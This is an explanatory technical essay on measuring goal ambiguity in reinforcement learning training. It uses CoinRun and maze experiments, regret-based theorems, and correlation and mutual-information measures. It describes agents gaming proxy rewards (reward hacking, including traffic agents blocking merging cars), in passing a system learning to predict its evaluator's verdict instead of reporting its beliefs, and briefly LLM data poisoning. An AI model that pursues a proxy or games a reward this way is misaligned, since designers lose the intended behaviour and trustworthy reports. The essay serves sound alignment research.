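# Measuring how ambiguous the goal is in a reinforcement learning training distribution

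## What does it mean for training to leave the goal ambiguous?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The designer's reward function scores what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The designer's goal reaches the agent only through those rewards. If two goals require the same behaviour in every situation the agent sees during training, the rewards cannot distinguish between them, and training leaves open which one the agent will pursue later. Goal ambiguity is the degree to which this happens. It matters because it can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

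Researchers have proposed several ways to measure goal ambiguity. A measure would help designers most if they had it before training and could use it to predict how often agents will go wrong.

### CoinRun and the cheese maze

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the episode, and no other reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end. The same thing happened in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner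 during training, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to the corner.

Each layout of the game or the maze is a level. Training draws levels at random from the training distribution, which gives the probability of each level. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to every available action in every state of a level. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal in a level if no other policy has a higher expected return there. A policy's regret in a level is how far its expected return falls below that of an optimal policy.

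*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses "goal" and "reward function" interchangeably, so that goals can be compared precisely. The intended goal, which many papers call the "true goal" or "true reward", is the reward function that the designer wants the agent to pursue and uses to train it. A proxy goal is a different reward function that calls for nearly the same behaviour in most training levels. In CoinRun, the intended goal is to reach the coin, and a proxy goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level. In this usage, saying that an agent pursues a goal describes its behaviour and does not imply that the agent represents the goal internally or wants anything.

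A single set of levels can have several proxies. The agent's behaviour in CoinRun fits both "move right" and "go to the wall", and Langosco and colleagues could tell the two apart only by building levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and walked through it every time.

### Exact ambiguity

Two goals are exactly ambiguous on a set of training situations if they have the same optimal policies in each of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this as goal-environment ambiguity. The paper models the world with a causal influence diagram, a graph that links chance events, the agent's decisions and a utility function, which serves as the reward. A training situation is a probability distribution σ over the chance events, and the developers train on a set S of these distributions.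 The environment is ambiguous between the training utility U and another utility Ũ if, for every σ in S, the policies that maximise expected U are exactly the policies that maximise expected Ũ.

Their own example is an agent that learns to label pieces of code as correct or faulty. A human engineer supplies the labels and is always right on the training examples. The goals "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" therefore have the same optimal policies in training. They require different labels for code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

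Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so no level could distinguish U from 2U. This has long been known in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. It was also known that observing an agent in a single fixed environment never determines its true reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who can freely vary how the environment responds to actions needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. The remaining ambiguity therefore depends heavily on which situations the observer sees. Langosco and colleagues drew the parallel with an agent that sees only some levels during training.

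Friedl and colleagues exclude the harmless cases with a second definition. A utility Ũ substantially diverges from U if, on at least one distribution, every policy that maximises Ũ earns far less U than the best policy would. They do not quantify "far less". They also call an agent robustly capable on a set of distributions if it produces an optimal policy for each of them.

They use these terms to prove a short lemma. Suppose a training method may return any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U, and the environment is ambiguous on S between U and some substantially divergent Ũ. Then the method may return an agent that misgeneralizes, optimizing Ũ on distributions outside S.

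The proof constructs an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every distribution, inside or outside S. On each training distribution, its policy maximises Ũ and, because of the ambiguity, also maximises U. The agent is therefore optimal by the standard of training, so the method may return it. But on some distribution, every policy that maximises Ũ does very badly on U. That distribution must lie outside S, because the two sets of optimal policies coincide on every distribution in S. There, the agent does very badly on U while competently optimising Ũ. In CoinRun, this is the agent that always runs to the end of the level.

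The paper applies the lemma to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it believes. Even if all the training feedback is correct, the system may learn to predict its evaluator's verdict instead.

### From possible to frequent

The lemma shows that misgeneralization can happen, but not how often. The word "may" appears in both the premise and the conclusion. Friedl and colleagues explain the premise in their appendix, where they call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could return either. A method would satisfy that condition whether it returned the misgeneralizing agent once in a million runs or every time.

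When training leaves the goal ambiguous, the learner determines in practice which goal is learned. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute the outcome to the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others, and to accidents such as the random starting values of its parameters. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up to one of the maze experiments, reports on more than 1,000 agents trained to find an object that both its colour and its shape identified. Tests then forced a choice between the two features. The agents detected the object through one particular colour channel, an arbitrary choice, and retraining by the same procedure on equally ambiguous levels, but with a different random seed, could change the preference.

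Anyone who wants a probability has to add an assumption about how the learner chooses. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assumed that training picks at random, with equal chances, among all the reward functions for which the trained behaviour is optimal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects this assumption. He argues that it would make an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes as likely as not to steal an albino snake, merely because no albino snake appeared in training. Modern systems do much better than that because they generalize from the features that situations share. This is a good objection to equal chances, but it doesn't provide other probabilities to use instead. Shared features can also favour the proxy, as they did for the CoinRun agents, because the right-hand end of a new level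 looks much like the right-hand end of an old one.

### Wrong rewards and plain incompetence

Goal ambiguity is different from reward misspecification, in which the reward function does not capture what the designer wants. CoinRun's reward is correctly specified. The agent gets a reward of 10 for the coin wherever it lies, in training and afterwards, and misses that reward if it runs past. If the designer had mistakenly rewarded reaching the end of the level instead, the same run would have received the full reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish misspecification from goal misgeneralization by the agent's score on the written reward, which is high after misspecification and low after goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which also uses CoinRun to separate the two faults, adds that both can occur in one system. Studies of ambiguity usually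 assume that the reward is correctly specified. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for instance, assume it is reliable in the rare levels that distinguish the goals, but concede that in practice a reward function may well be wrong in such corner cases.

An agent can also fail in a new level because it can no longer act competently. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent, which learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner smoothly around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization. Their definition also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new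 setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task.

Langosco and colleagues tried to draw this boundary by calculation. In a small grid world, they computed the probability that a path came from something seeking a goal rather than from an unoptimized program. The probability was 0.9999 for a path that led competently to the wrong square and about 0.07 for one that got stuck. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

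A change that reduces one of the two failures can increase the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. A better world model should make the agent more competent in new situations. But if the reward estimate is biased, it can also make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong goal. A single count of all failures would not show these opposite effects.

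### A maze with two places

Exact ambiguity is a yes-or-no property, and an agent can misgeneralize without it. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent gained reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. The training episodes contained some information that distinguished the two goals, since the agent was rewarded for the apples it ate and never for shields, but there was too little of it. Such cases require a measure of how ambiguous the goal is, which is easy to calculate in a simple example.

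An example is a large collection of mazes in which a mouse can go to one of two places, the corner or one other, and an episode ends when it reaches either. The cheese is in the corner in all but a share α of the mazes, where it is in the other place. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and no other reward, and rewards are not discounted. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

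If α is 0, the two goals are exactly ambiguous and the lemma applies. A mouse that always heads for the corner earns the full return of 1 in training but 0 in any new maze with the cheese elsewhere. If α is above 0, the goals are no longer exactly ambiguous, because the best policy for the proxy goal earns nothing in some training mazes. Such a maze is a distinguishing level, meaning that some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal, and α is the distinguishing share. Training may still put only slight pressure against heading for the corner. The corner-going mouse has an average training return of 1 − α, so when α is 0.01 it earns 0.99, while a mouse that follows the cheese earns 1.

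The example simplifies an environment from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who placed the mouse in a 13-by-13 grid with random walls. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and included 0 and 1 for comparison.

### What a measurement needs

The proposed measures of ambiguity differ most usefully in what someone must have in hand to compute them.

| What the measure needs | Example | Available before training? |
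|---|---|---|
| The levels and their rewards | The range of goals that fit optimal behaviour in those levels | Yes, in principle |
| The levels and a named proxy goal | The distinguishing share α, or the correlation between the two rewards | Yes |
| The untrained learner as well | Which features this type of network tends to pick up | Yes, though often with data from earlier training runs |
| The trained agent | A behavioural probe, which places the agent in held-out distinguishing levels and records which goal it pursues | No |

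In the mouse example, someone can calculate α only after thinking of the corner as a rival goal. A designer worried about a different proxy would sort the same mazes differently and get a different α.

The levels alone may also not be enough. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on either one maze task or two in sequence, and found that swapping the order of two tasks could significantly change which objects the agents preferred afterwards. A number computed from the pooled levels would be the same in either order. Their forecasting method uses the whole training history and a simple model of the learner, fitted to the behaviour of trained agents.

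A designer will want to know whether each of these numbers can be computed before training, while the levels are still easy to change, and whether it predicts the misgeneralization rate. That rate is the share of new distinguishing levels in which trained agents competently pursue the proxy goal, averaged over several training runs because the random seed can change the result. A behavioural probe measures the rate directly, but only after training, so it can't serve as a forecast. The distinguishing share can be computed before training if someone can name the proxy and sort the levels, but only experiments can show how well it predicts the rate.

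## How is the share of distinguishing levels defined and counted?

In the two-place maze, we can sort the levels by where the cheese is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a rule that works for any pair of goals. For each level, it compares the policies that are best for the proxy goal with those that are best for the intended goal.

### Sorting the levels

Let R be the intended goal and R̃ the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for R̃ in that level is also optimal for R there. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly in such a level earns the maximum reward under R, so training there does not discourage pursuing the proxy. For a constant C ≥ 0, a level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for R̃ in that level has a regret of more than C under R.

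Swapping the intended goal and the proxy can change whether a level is distinguishing, because the label depends only on whether training discourages pursuing the proxy over the intended goal. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese but leave the corner open, no policy can earn any reward. Every policy is then optimal for the intended goal, including those that head for the corner, so the maze is non-distinguishing. If walls instead close off the corner and leave the cheese open, every policy is optimal for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese and earns nothing, so the maze is distinguishing.

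This is a looser condition than the exact ambiguity of Friedl and colleagues. The maze with the walled-off cheese does not meet their definition, because every policy is optimal for the cheese but only some policies reach the corner. Their lemma would still hold under the looser condition, since its proof only requires that an agent optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal in training.

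The full name of the second category is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". It includes "possibly" because a level may have many proxy-optimal policies, and the level counts if at least one of them does badly. For example, the shortest route to the cheese in a maze might be 20 steps, and a route that visits the corner first might be 50. In the experiments, each step multiplies later rewards by 0.999, so a mouse that goes straight to the cheese earns 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that visits the corner first earns about 0.95, a regret of 0.03, while one that stays in the corner has a regret of 0.98. Both mice that visit the corner are optimal for the proxy if they take a shortest path there. Training strongly discourages staying in the corner but has little effect on a mouse that continues to the cheese.

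The constant C sets how large the shortfall must be before a level counts. With C = 0, every level falls into one category or the other. With a larger C, some levels fall into neither, because pursuing the proxy there produces a shortfall, but never one larger than C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept this gap on the grounds that optimizing a wrong goal often drives the return on the right one very low.

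### Why rare distinguishing levels may not be enough

The same paper describes the move from training to deployment by how often C-distinguishing levels appear. They have probability α in the training distribution and a larger probability β in the deployment distribution, and non-distinguishing levels make up the rest of each. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent rarely meets a distinguishing level until it is deployed.

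Real training seldom finds the best possible policy, so the paper assumes that training may produce any policy whose average training return is within some tolerance ε of the best. Theorem 1 assumes that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best possible return on the intended goal.

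The proof builds such a policy. In every distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal policy whose regret exceeds C, which must exist by the definition of a distinguishing level. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal policy. A single policy can switch between these because it observes which level it is in. It is therefore optimal for the proxy in every level, including in deployment.

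In training, this policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, where proxy-optimal behaviour is also best for the intended goal. It loses at most 1 in a distinguishing level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Distinguishing levels have probability α in training, so the policy's average loss is at most α. Since α ≤ ε, training may return this policy. In deployment, distinguishing levels have probability β and the policy loses more than C in each, so its average loss is more than βC. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, its average loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

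Like the lemma, the theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible. Policies that follow the cheese are within the tolerance too, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model which policy a network would find. The tolerance is also hard to know in advance because it isn't a setting in the training code, and a designer could estimate it only from how far trained agents fall short.

The theorem also doesn't cover values of α above ε, but similar arithmetic gives a limit there. Any policy within the tolerance has an average training regret of at most ε. Distinguishing levels contribute α times the average regret within them, so that average cannot exceed ε/α. If distinguishing levels have the same distribution in deployment as in training, the limit applies in deployment too. The limit therefore tightens gradually as α rises above ε. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.5 when α is 0.02 and 0.1 when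 α is 0.1.

### Weighing levels by what the proxy costs

The proof of Theorem 1 treats every distinguishing level as if it could cost the full return of 1. A finer measure uses the actual cost. Choose a policy π̃ that pursues the proxy, and average its regret on the intended goal over the training distribution:

expected regret = Σ (probability of the level) × (regret of π̃ in that level)

Non-distinguishing levels add nothing to this sum, so it equals α times the average regret in the distinguishing levels. The two measures can rank training distributions in opposite orders:

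| Training distribution | Distinguishing share α | Regret in each distinguishing level | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing levels rare but costly | 1% | 1 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Distinguishing levels common but cheap | 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 |

The distribution with common, low-regret distinguishing levels has an α of 10%, compared with 1% for the other, so it looks ten times better at separating the goals by that measure, but the proxy-pursuing policy has half as much expected regret on it. If the tolerance were 0.0075, training could return that policy from the first distribution but not from the second. Expected regret is therefore the better guide to whether a given policy is within the tolerance.

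Abdel Sadek and colleagues define expected regret for any policy and distribution, but they use it to choose training levels and instead describe their training distributions by α. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces an earlier, related measure, a distance between reward functions called EPIC. The paper proves that when a policy is optimal for one reward function, a function of this distance bounds its regret under the other, though the actual regret may be well below that bound.

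Computing the exact figure takes more work than counting levels. It requires choosing which proxy-optimal policy to score, and in the 20-step maze the figure could be 0.03 or 0.98 depending on that choice. Reporting both the lowest and highest values would avoid an arbitrary choice. The calculation also requires the best possible return in each level. The researchers computed this with a shortest-path algorithm for the two cheese mazes, but for the maze with keys and chests they had to evaluate 21,600 possible orders of collection in each level.

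Regret is also an incomplete measure of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that comparison with the best possible outcome cannot separate a merely suboptimal result from a catastrophic one. They propose also comparing performance with a baseline, the value that would result if nobody deployed the agent. If the best return is 1 and the agent gets 0.5, its regret is 0.5 whatever the baseline is, but the agent was useful if the baseline is 0.2 and did damage if it is 0.8. This limitation matters more for judging how bad the resulting behaviour would be than for predicting what training will discourage, since training responds to reward.

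### Labelling levels in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments, including the corner maze, on the same kind of grid. For each, they wrote one generator that makes mostly non-distinguishing levels and another that makes mostly distinguishing ones. They drew from the second with probability α, so they set α directly and didn't need to estimate it. They labeled levels with a quick check.

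| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Labelled non-distinguishing | Labelled distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

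In the corner maze, the label is always right when the cheese is in the corner, because a shortest path to the cheese is also a shortest path to the corner. If walls block the way, no policy gets any reward under either goal. When the cheese is elsewhere, the label is wrong if the mouse cannot reach the cheese, because the maze is then formally non-distinguishing. The researchers note that such a maze has the same effect as lowering α slightly.

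The dish maze has the same flaw, but the regret from following the proxy varies less. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so the mouse can't collect the cheese afterwards. No shortest path in these grids exceeds the 128-step limit, and even cheese 128 steps away is worth 0.88. A mouse that goes to a separate dish when it could have reached the cheese therefore has a regret of at least 0.88. In the corner maze, visiting the corner may only delay the mouse briefly. The same α can therefore represent different amounts of pressure against the proxy.

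The keys and chests environment fits the definitions least well. An agent pursuing the intended goal also needs keys, and may do best to make a short detour to collect several at once if that lets it open later chests sooner. The proxy rewards larger detours. When there are 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent pursuing the proxy still opens chests eventually, though it may gather the keys sooner than is ideal. By the strict standard of C = 0, even a small resulting delay would make the level distinguishing. When there are 10 keys and 3 chests, hoarding keys usually wastes time, but it wastes none if all the keys happen to lie on the best route through the chests.

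Suppose the best policy opens the three chests at steps 20, 40 and 60, and a key-collecting policy opens them at steps 80, 90 and 100. If the return is divided by three to keep it between 0 and 1, the key-collecting policy's regret is roughly 0.05. If its detours use up the time limit before it opens the last chest, the regret is closer to a third. Both kinds of level get the same label. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it difficult even to define a proxy reward for scoring agents in this environment, so they reported the average number of keys an agent was carrying instead. Here, α is best read as the share of levels where keys are plentiful.

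### One share for each proxy

α depends on the proxy, so it can be high for one and zero for another. Brown and Young trained agents in mazes where the goal object had both a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. If a tenth of those mazes also had a red ring closer to the agent than the cross, α would be 10% for the proxy "go to the nearest red object" and 0 for "go to the nearest cross". A designer who had thought only of colour would find the 10% reassuring, even though shape would still be completely confounded with the intended goal.

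The training method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend searches for levels where the current agent has high regret, so they do not assume that the designer knows the proxy. Calculating expected regret, like calculating α, does require knowing the proxy, because expected regret is calculated for a policy that pursues a particular proxy.

### What counts as a level

The share also depends on what counts as a level. In the corner maze, about 7% of levels from the distinguishing generator are unsolvable, compared with about 18% from the non-distinguishing generator, where walls can more easily seal off the cheese. At a nominal α of 1%, roughly 0.93% of all levels are therefore both solvable and distinguishing. If the designer discards unsolvable levels before counting, the share rises to about 1.13%, although the agent can learn from the same levels either way.

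Grouping can change the share much more. In the two-place maze with α = 1%, redefining a level as a bundle of ten mazes, from which each episode draws one at random, raises the share to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, because a bundle is distinguishing if any of its mazes is. The agent's experience does not change, and the expected regret of the corner-going mouse stays at 0.01. This is another advantage of measuring expected regret.

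Neither measure reflects how varied the distinguishing levels are. In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the cheese within a small square region around the corner in the distinguishing training levels, then tested with cheese anywhere in the maze. A mouse that stays in the corner misses the cheese whether it is two cells away or on the far side, so the restriction can leave both α and expected regret almost unchanged. But the agent never learns what to do when the cheese is far away, and the ε/α limit no longer applies in deployment.

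### Share or number?

The number of distinguishing levels depends on the total number of levels as well as on the distinguishing share, α, so a share of 1% could mean ten levels or ten million. In the corner and dish experiments, each round of training used 256 levels and 32,768 steps, and a standard run lasted 200 million steps, or about 1.56 million levels. An α of 0.1 therefore gives about 156,000 distinguishing levels per run, and an α of 0.00001 gives about 16. At α = 0.001, roughly three rounds in four contain no distinguishing levels.

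Rare distinguishing levels are hard to rule out by sampling. If a designer inspects 10,000 random levels and finds none, α could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. At that share, a run of this length would include about 470 distinguishing levels.

Theorem 1 uses the share rather than a count, but the length of training can still matter through ε, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested longer training in the dish maze, with three training runs per setting. At α = 0.001, agents trained on randomly drawn levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, extra training had diminishing returns, even after 1.5 billion steps.

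That result doesn't show that the share of distinguishing levels matters more than their number. A run of 1.5 billion steps at α = 0.0001 contains about 1,170 distinguishing levels. A standard run at α = 0.001 contains about 1,560, and agents were still misgeneralizing at that point. A cleaner test would hold the number of distinguishing levels fixed while adding ordinary ones.

Research on language models has found both patterns. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the number of malicious documents in the training data determined whether an attack worked, regardless of their percentage. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that share mattered when models learned facts from a small part of a data mixture. When that part's share was low, training longer barely helped. Neither experiment involved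 an agent choosing between two goals, so it is safest to report the number of distinguishing levels alongside α.

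## Can correlation or mutual information between the two rewards measure ambiguity?

A designer can measure correlation without sorting the levels, as α requires, or finding the best possible return in each one, as expected regret requires. The designer runs some policy in the training levels, records how much intended reward and proxy reward it earns, and calculates how strongly the two are correlated. Researchers often describe goal misgeneralization in similar terms. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), it requires either training levels with too little variety or a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not afterward.

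The usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

ρ = E[(R − mean of R) × (R̃ − mean of R̃)] / (σ_R × σ_R̃)

Here R is the intended reward, R̃ is the proxy reward, E is an average over the data and σ is a standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two rewards plotted against each other form a rising straight line, −1 if they form a falling one and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The numerator is the covariance, which is also used to forecast which traits training will amplify in a language model.

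Mutual information is the number of bits that one reward reveals about the other:

I(R; R̃) = Σ p(r, r̃) × log₂[p(r, r̃) / (p(r) × p(r̃))]

The sum runs over every pair of values the rewards can take. It is 0 if the rewards are independent, and at most 1 bit if each reward can only be 0 or 1.

Correlation and mutual information both describe a set of data, and neither formula has a term for levels. The designer must therefore choose a reference policy to generate the data and decide whether each data point is a step, an episode or a level.

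### The two-place maze

Suppose the reference policy sends the mouse to each of the two places half the time, wherever the cheese is, and the proxy reward is 1 for ending in the corner. Then the two rewards are always equal in an ordinary maze, and exactly one of them is 1 in a distinguishing maze.

Over many episodes, each reward has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. Both rewards are 1 in a fraction (1 − α)/2 of episodes, so their covariance is (1 − α)/2 − 1/4, or (1 − 2α)/4. Dividing by the variance gives a correlation of 1 − 2α.

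The mutual information between the two rewards is 1 − H(α) bits, where H(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α) is the binary entropy of α. The intended reward alone is a coin toss, which carries 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the designer knows the proxy reward, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the maze is distinguishing, which is H(α) bits.

| Distinguishing share α | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
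|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.98 | 0.92 |

Mutual information is the same at 1% and 99%, even though a mouse that heads for the corner almost always finds the cheese at 1% and almost never does at 99%. It doesn't distinguish agreement from opposition, because knowing one reward is equally useful for guessing the other in both cases. Its usual advantage over correlation is that it detects nonlinear relationships, but this maze has none, and the correlation here determines the mutual information.

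Both measures also compress the cases of interest into a narrow range. The values of α that Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied, from 0.00001 to 0.1, would correspond to correlations from 0.99998 down to 0.80. Estimating either measure from a sample is as unreliable as estimating α that way, since a sample with no distinguishing maze gives a correlation of exactly 1.

### The choice of reference policy

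The formula 1 − 2α depends on the reference policy being a coin toss. Other reference policies give very different results on the same mazes. α is 1% throughout the table.

| Reference policy | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to each place half the time | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Goes to the corner 90% of the time | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Goes to the corner 99% of the time | 0.70 | 0.06 |
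| Always goes to the corner | Undefined | 0 |
| Follows the cheese in half of episodes and goes to the corner in the other half | −0.005 | Almost 0 |

If the mouse always goes to the corner, the proxy reward never varies. The correlation is then undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by the proxy reward's standard deviation, which is 0. Mutual information is defined, but it is 0, the same value that two unrelated goals would produce.

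The last row mixes data from two competent mice, one pursuing the intended goal and the other the proxy. In the 99% of mazes with cheese in the corner, both mice earn both rewards. The rewards vary only in the remaining mazes, where one is 1 and the other is 0. The correlation is therefore slightly negative, even though the same behaviour achieves both goals in 99% of mazes.

We also can't tell from the correlation which goal the reference policy was pursuing. The correlation is 0.95 for a mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time and to the corner otherwise, and it is the same for a mouse that does the reverse. This is because swapping the two rewards turns one case into the other, and correlation is symmetric.

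One remedy is to calculate the correlation separately within each maze and then average. For any reference policy that sometimes visits each place, the correlation is 1 in every ordinary maze and −1 in every distinguishing maze, so the average is 1 − 2α. But this requires several episodes in every level, and it only gives α, which can be measured more directly. It also works less well in the corner maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, where a mouse can earn both rewards in a distinguishing level by visiting the corner and then the cheese. The correlation within that level depends on how often the reference policy does this.

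### Steps, episodes or levels

The figures so far treat each episode as one data point. Suppose every walk takes 20 steps and the designer correlates the rewards step by step. Both rewards are 0 on the first 19 steps of every episode. These matching zeros look like agreement and raise the correlation from 0 to 0.49 at α = 50%. If every maze is distinguishing, they raise it from −1 to −0.03, so two directly opposed goals look unrelated.

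An incompetent reference policy can have the same effect on data from whole episodes. If the mouse wanders and reaches neither place in 90% of episodes, the correlation at α = 10% is 0.89 instead of 0.80. Random behaviour is the easiest data to collect before training, but it can make the goals look more alike than they are.

A designer could instead treat each level as a data point and correlate the best possible returns under the two goals. This fails in a different way, because the correlation measures whether mazes that are easy for one goal are also easy for the other, not whether one policy can satisfy both. In the two-place maze, the best return is 1 under both goals in every level, so there is again no variation and no correlation.

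### Mutual information with something else

No study seems to have used mutual information between two rewards to measure goal ambiguity in reinforcement learning, though mutual information has other uses in the field. For example, *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) uses the mutual information between the goal state given to an agent and the state it reaches as a training objective.

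*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) is the closest work. It proves that if nothing is known beforehand about how actions lead from one state to another, learning the optimal policy gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. With three states and two actions, that is 3 bits. The amount is the same for every non-constant reward function, so it could not distinguish a cheese-seeking goal from a corner-seeking one.

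A more useful measure is the mutual information between the agent's goal and its behavior. Suppose the mouse's goal is equally likely to be the cheese or the corner, and an observer watches it behave optimally. The observer gains 1 bit about the goal from a distinguishing maze and none from an ordinary one. If a share α of mazes are distinguishing, the observer gains 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ bits on average after n randomly drawn mazes. At α = 1%, that is 0.01 bits after one maze and 0.63 after a hundred. This measure needs no reference policy and accounts for the number of levels as well as the share that are distinguishing. But it still requires a list of possible goals, and it measures what a perfect observer could infer, which may be far more than a neural network learns from the same levels.

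### Evidence from wrong reward functions

Most research on correlated rewards concerns reward misspecification, where the designer trains the agent on a proxy instead of the true reward. This can lead to reward hacking, where the agent does well on the proxy but badly on the true reward.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine proxies for tasks in traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward. To check whether the proxies were simply poor, the researchers used 30 episodes to calculate the correlation between proxy and true reward for an agent very early in training and again when it earned the most proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained agent, but reward hacking occurred even where it was strongly positive. The correlation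 was still somewhat informative, because very highly correlated pairs showed no hacking and negatively correlated pairs showed the most.

Thirty episodes would be far too few for the two-place maze, because at α = 1% there is a 74% chance that none of them contains a distinguishing level.

In one of the traffic tasks, the intended goal was short commutes, but the proxy used average speed instead of commute time. Large networks learned to stop cars on the slip road so that they never merged, which kept the highway fast. This was the only case in which Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied a similar pair of rewards in the same kind of simulator, but took its data from a policy that drives like a human, and found a clear positive correlation. The set-ups may have differed in other ways too, but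 the contrast is consistent with the maze result about reference policies.

Laidlaw and colleagues build this dependence into their definition. They call a proxy r-correlated with the true reward if the two have a Pearson correlation of r > 0 over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic task, the human-like reference policy scored about −2,300 on the true reward, while agents trained on the proxy without safeguards scored about −57,000. These agents had moved into situations that the reference policy almost never met, where the proxy no longer correlated with the true reward.

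They also proved a limit on the damage, which Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, later sharpened:

gain in true reward ≥ r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²)

Gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in units of the reward's standard deviation under that policy, and z is the gain in proxy reward. The χ² divergence measures how much the new situations differ from those under the reference policy. To calculate it, we divide how often each situation occurs now by how often it occurred under the reference policy, average this ratio over the new situations, and subtract 1.

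The inequality also works when the levels change, since it only compares how often situations occur. In the two-place maze with α = 1% and a coin-tossing reference policy, r is 0.98. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a z of 1. In the training mazes, it reaches the corner twice as often as the coin-tossing mouse, so χ² is also 1. The inequality then guarantees an intended return of at least 0.99, which equals the mouse's actual return.

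If 90% of mazes in deployment are distinguishing, the mouse ends up in an empty corner in 90% of episodes, compared with 0.5% in the reference data, and χ² rises to about 161. The mouse's actual return is 0.1, but the guaranteed return falls to −0.27, which guarantees nothing because returns cannot be negative.

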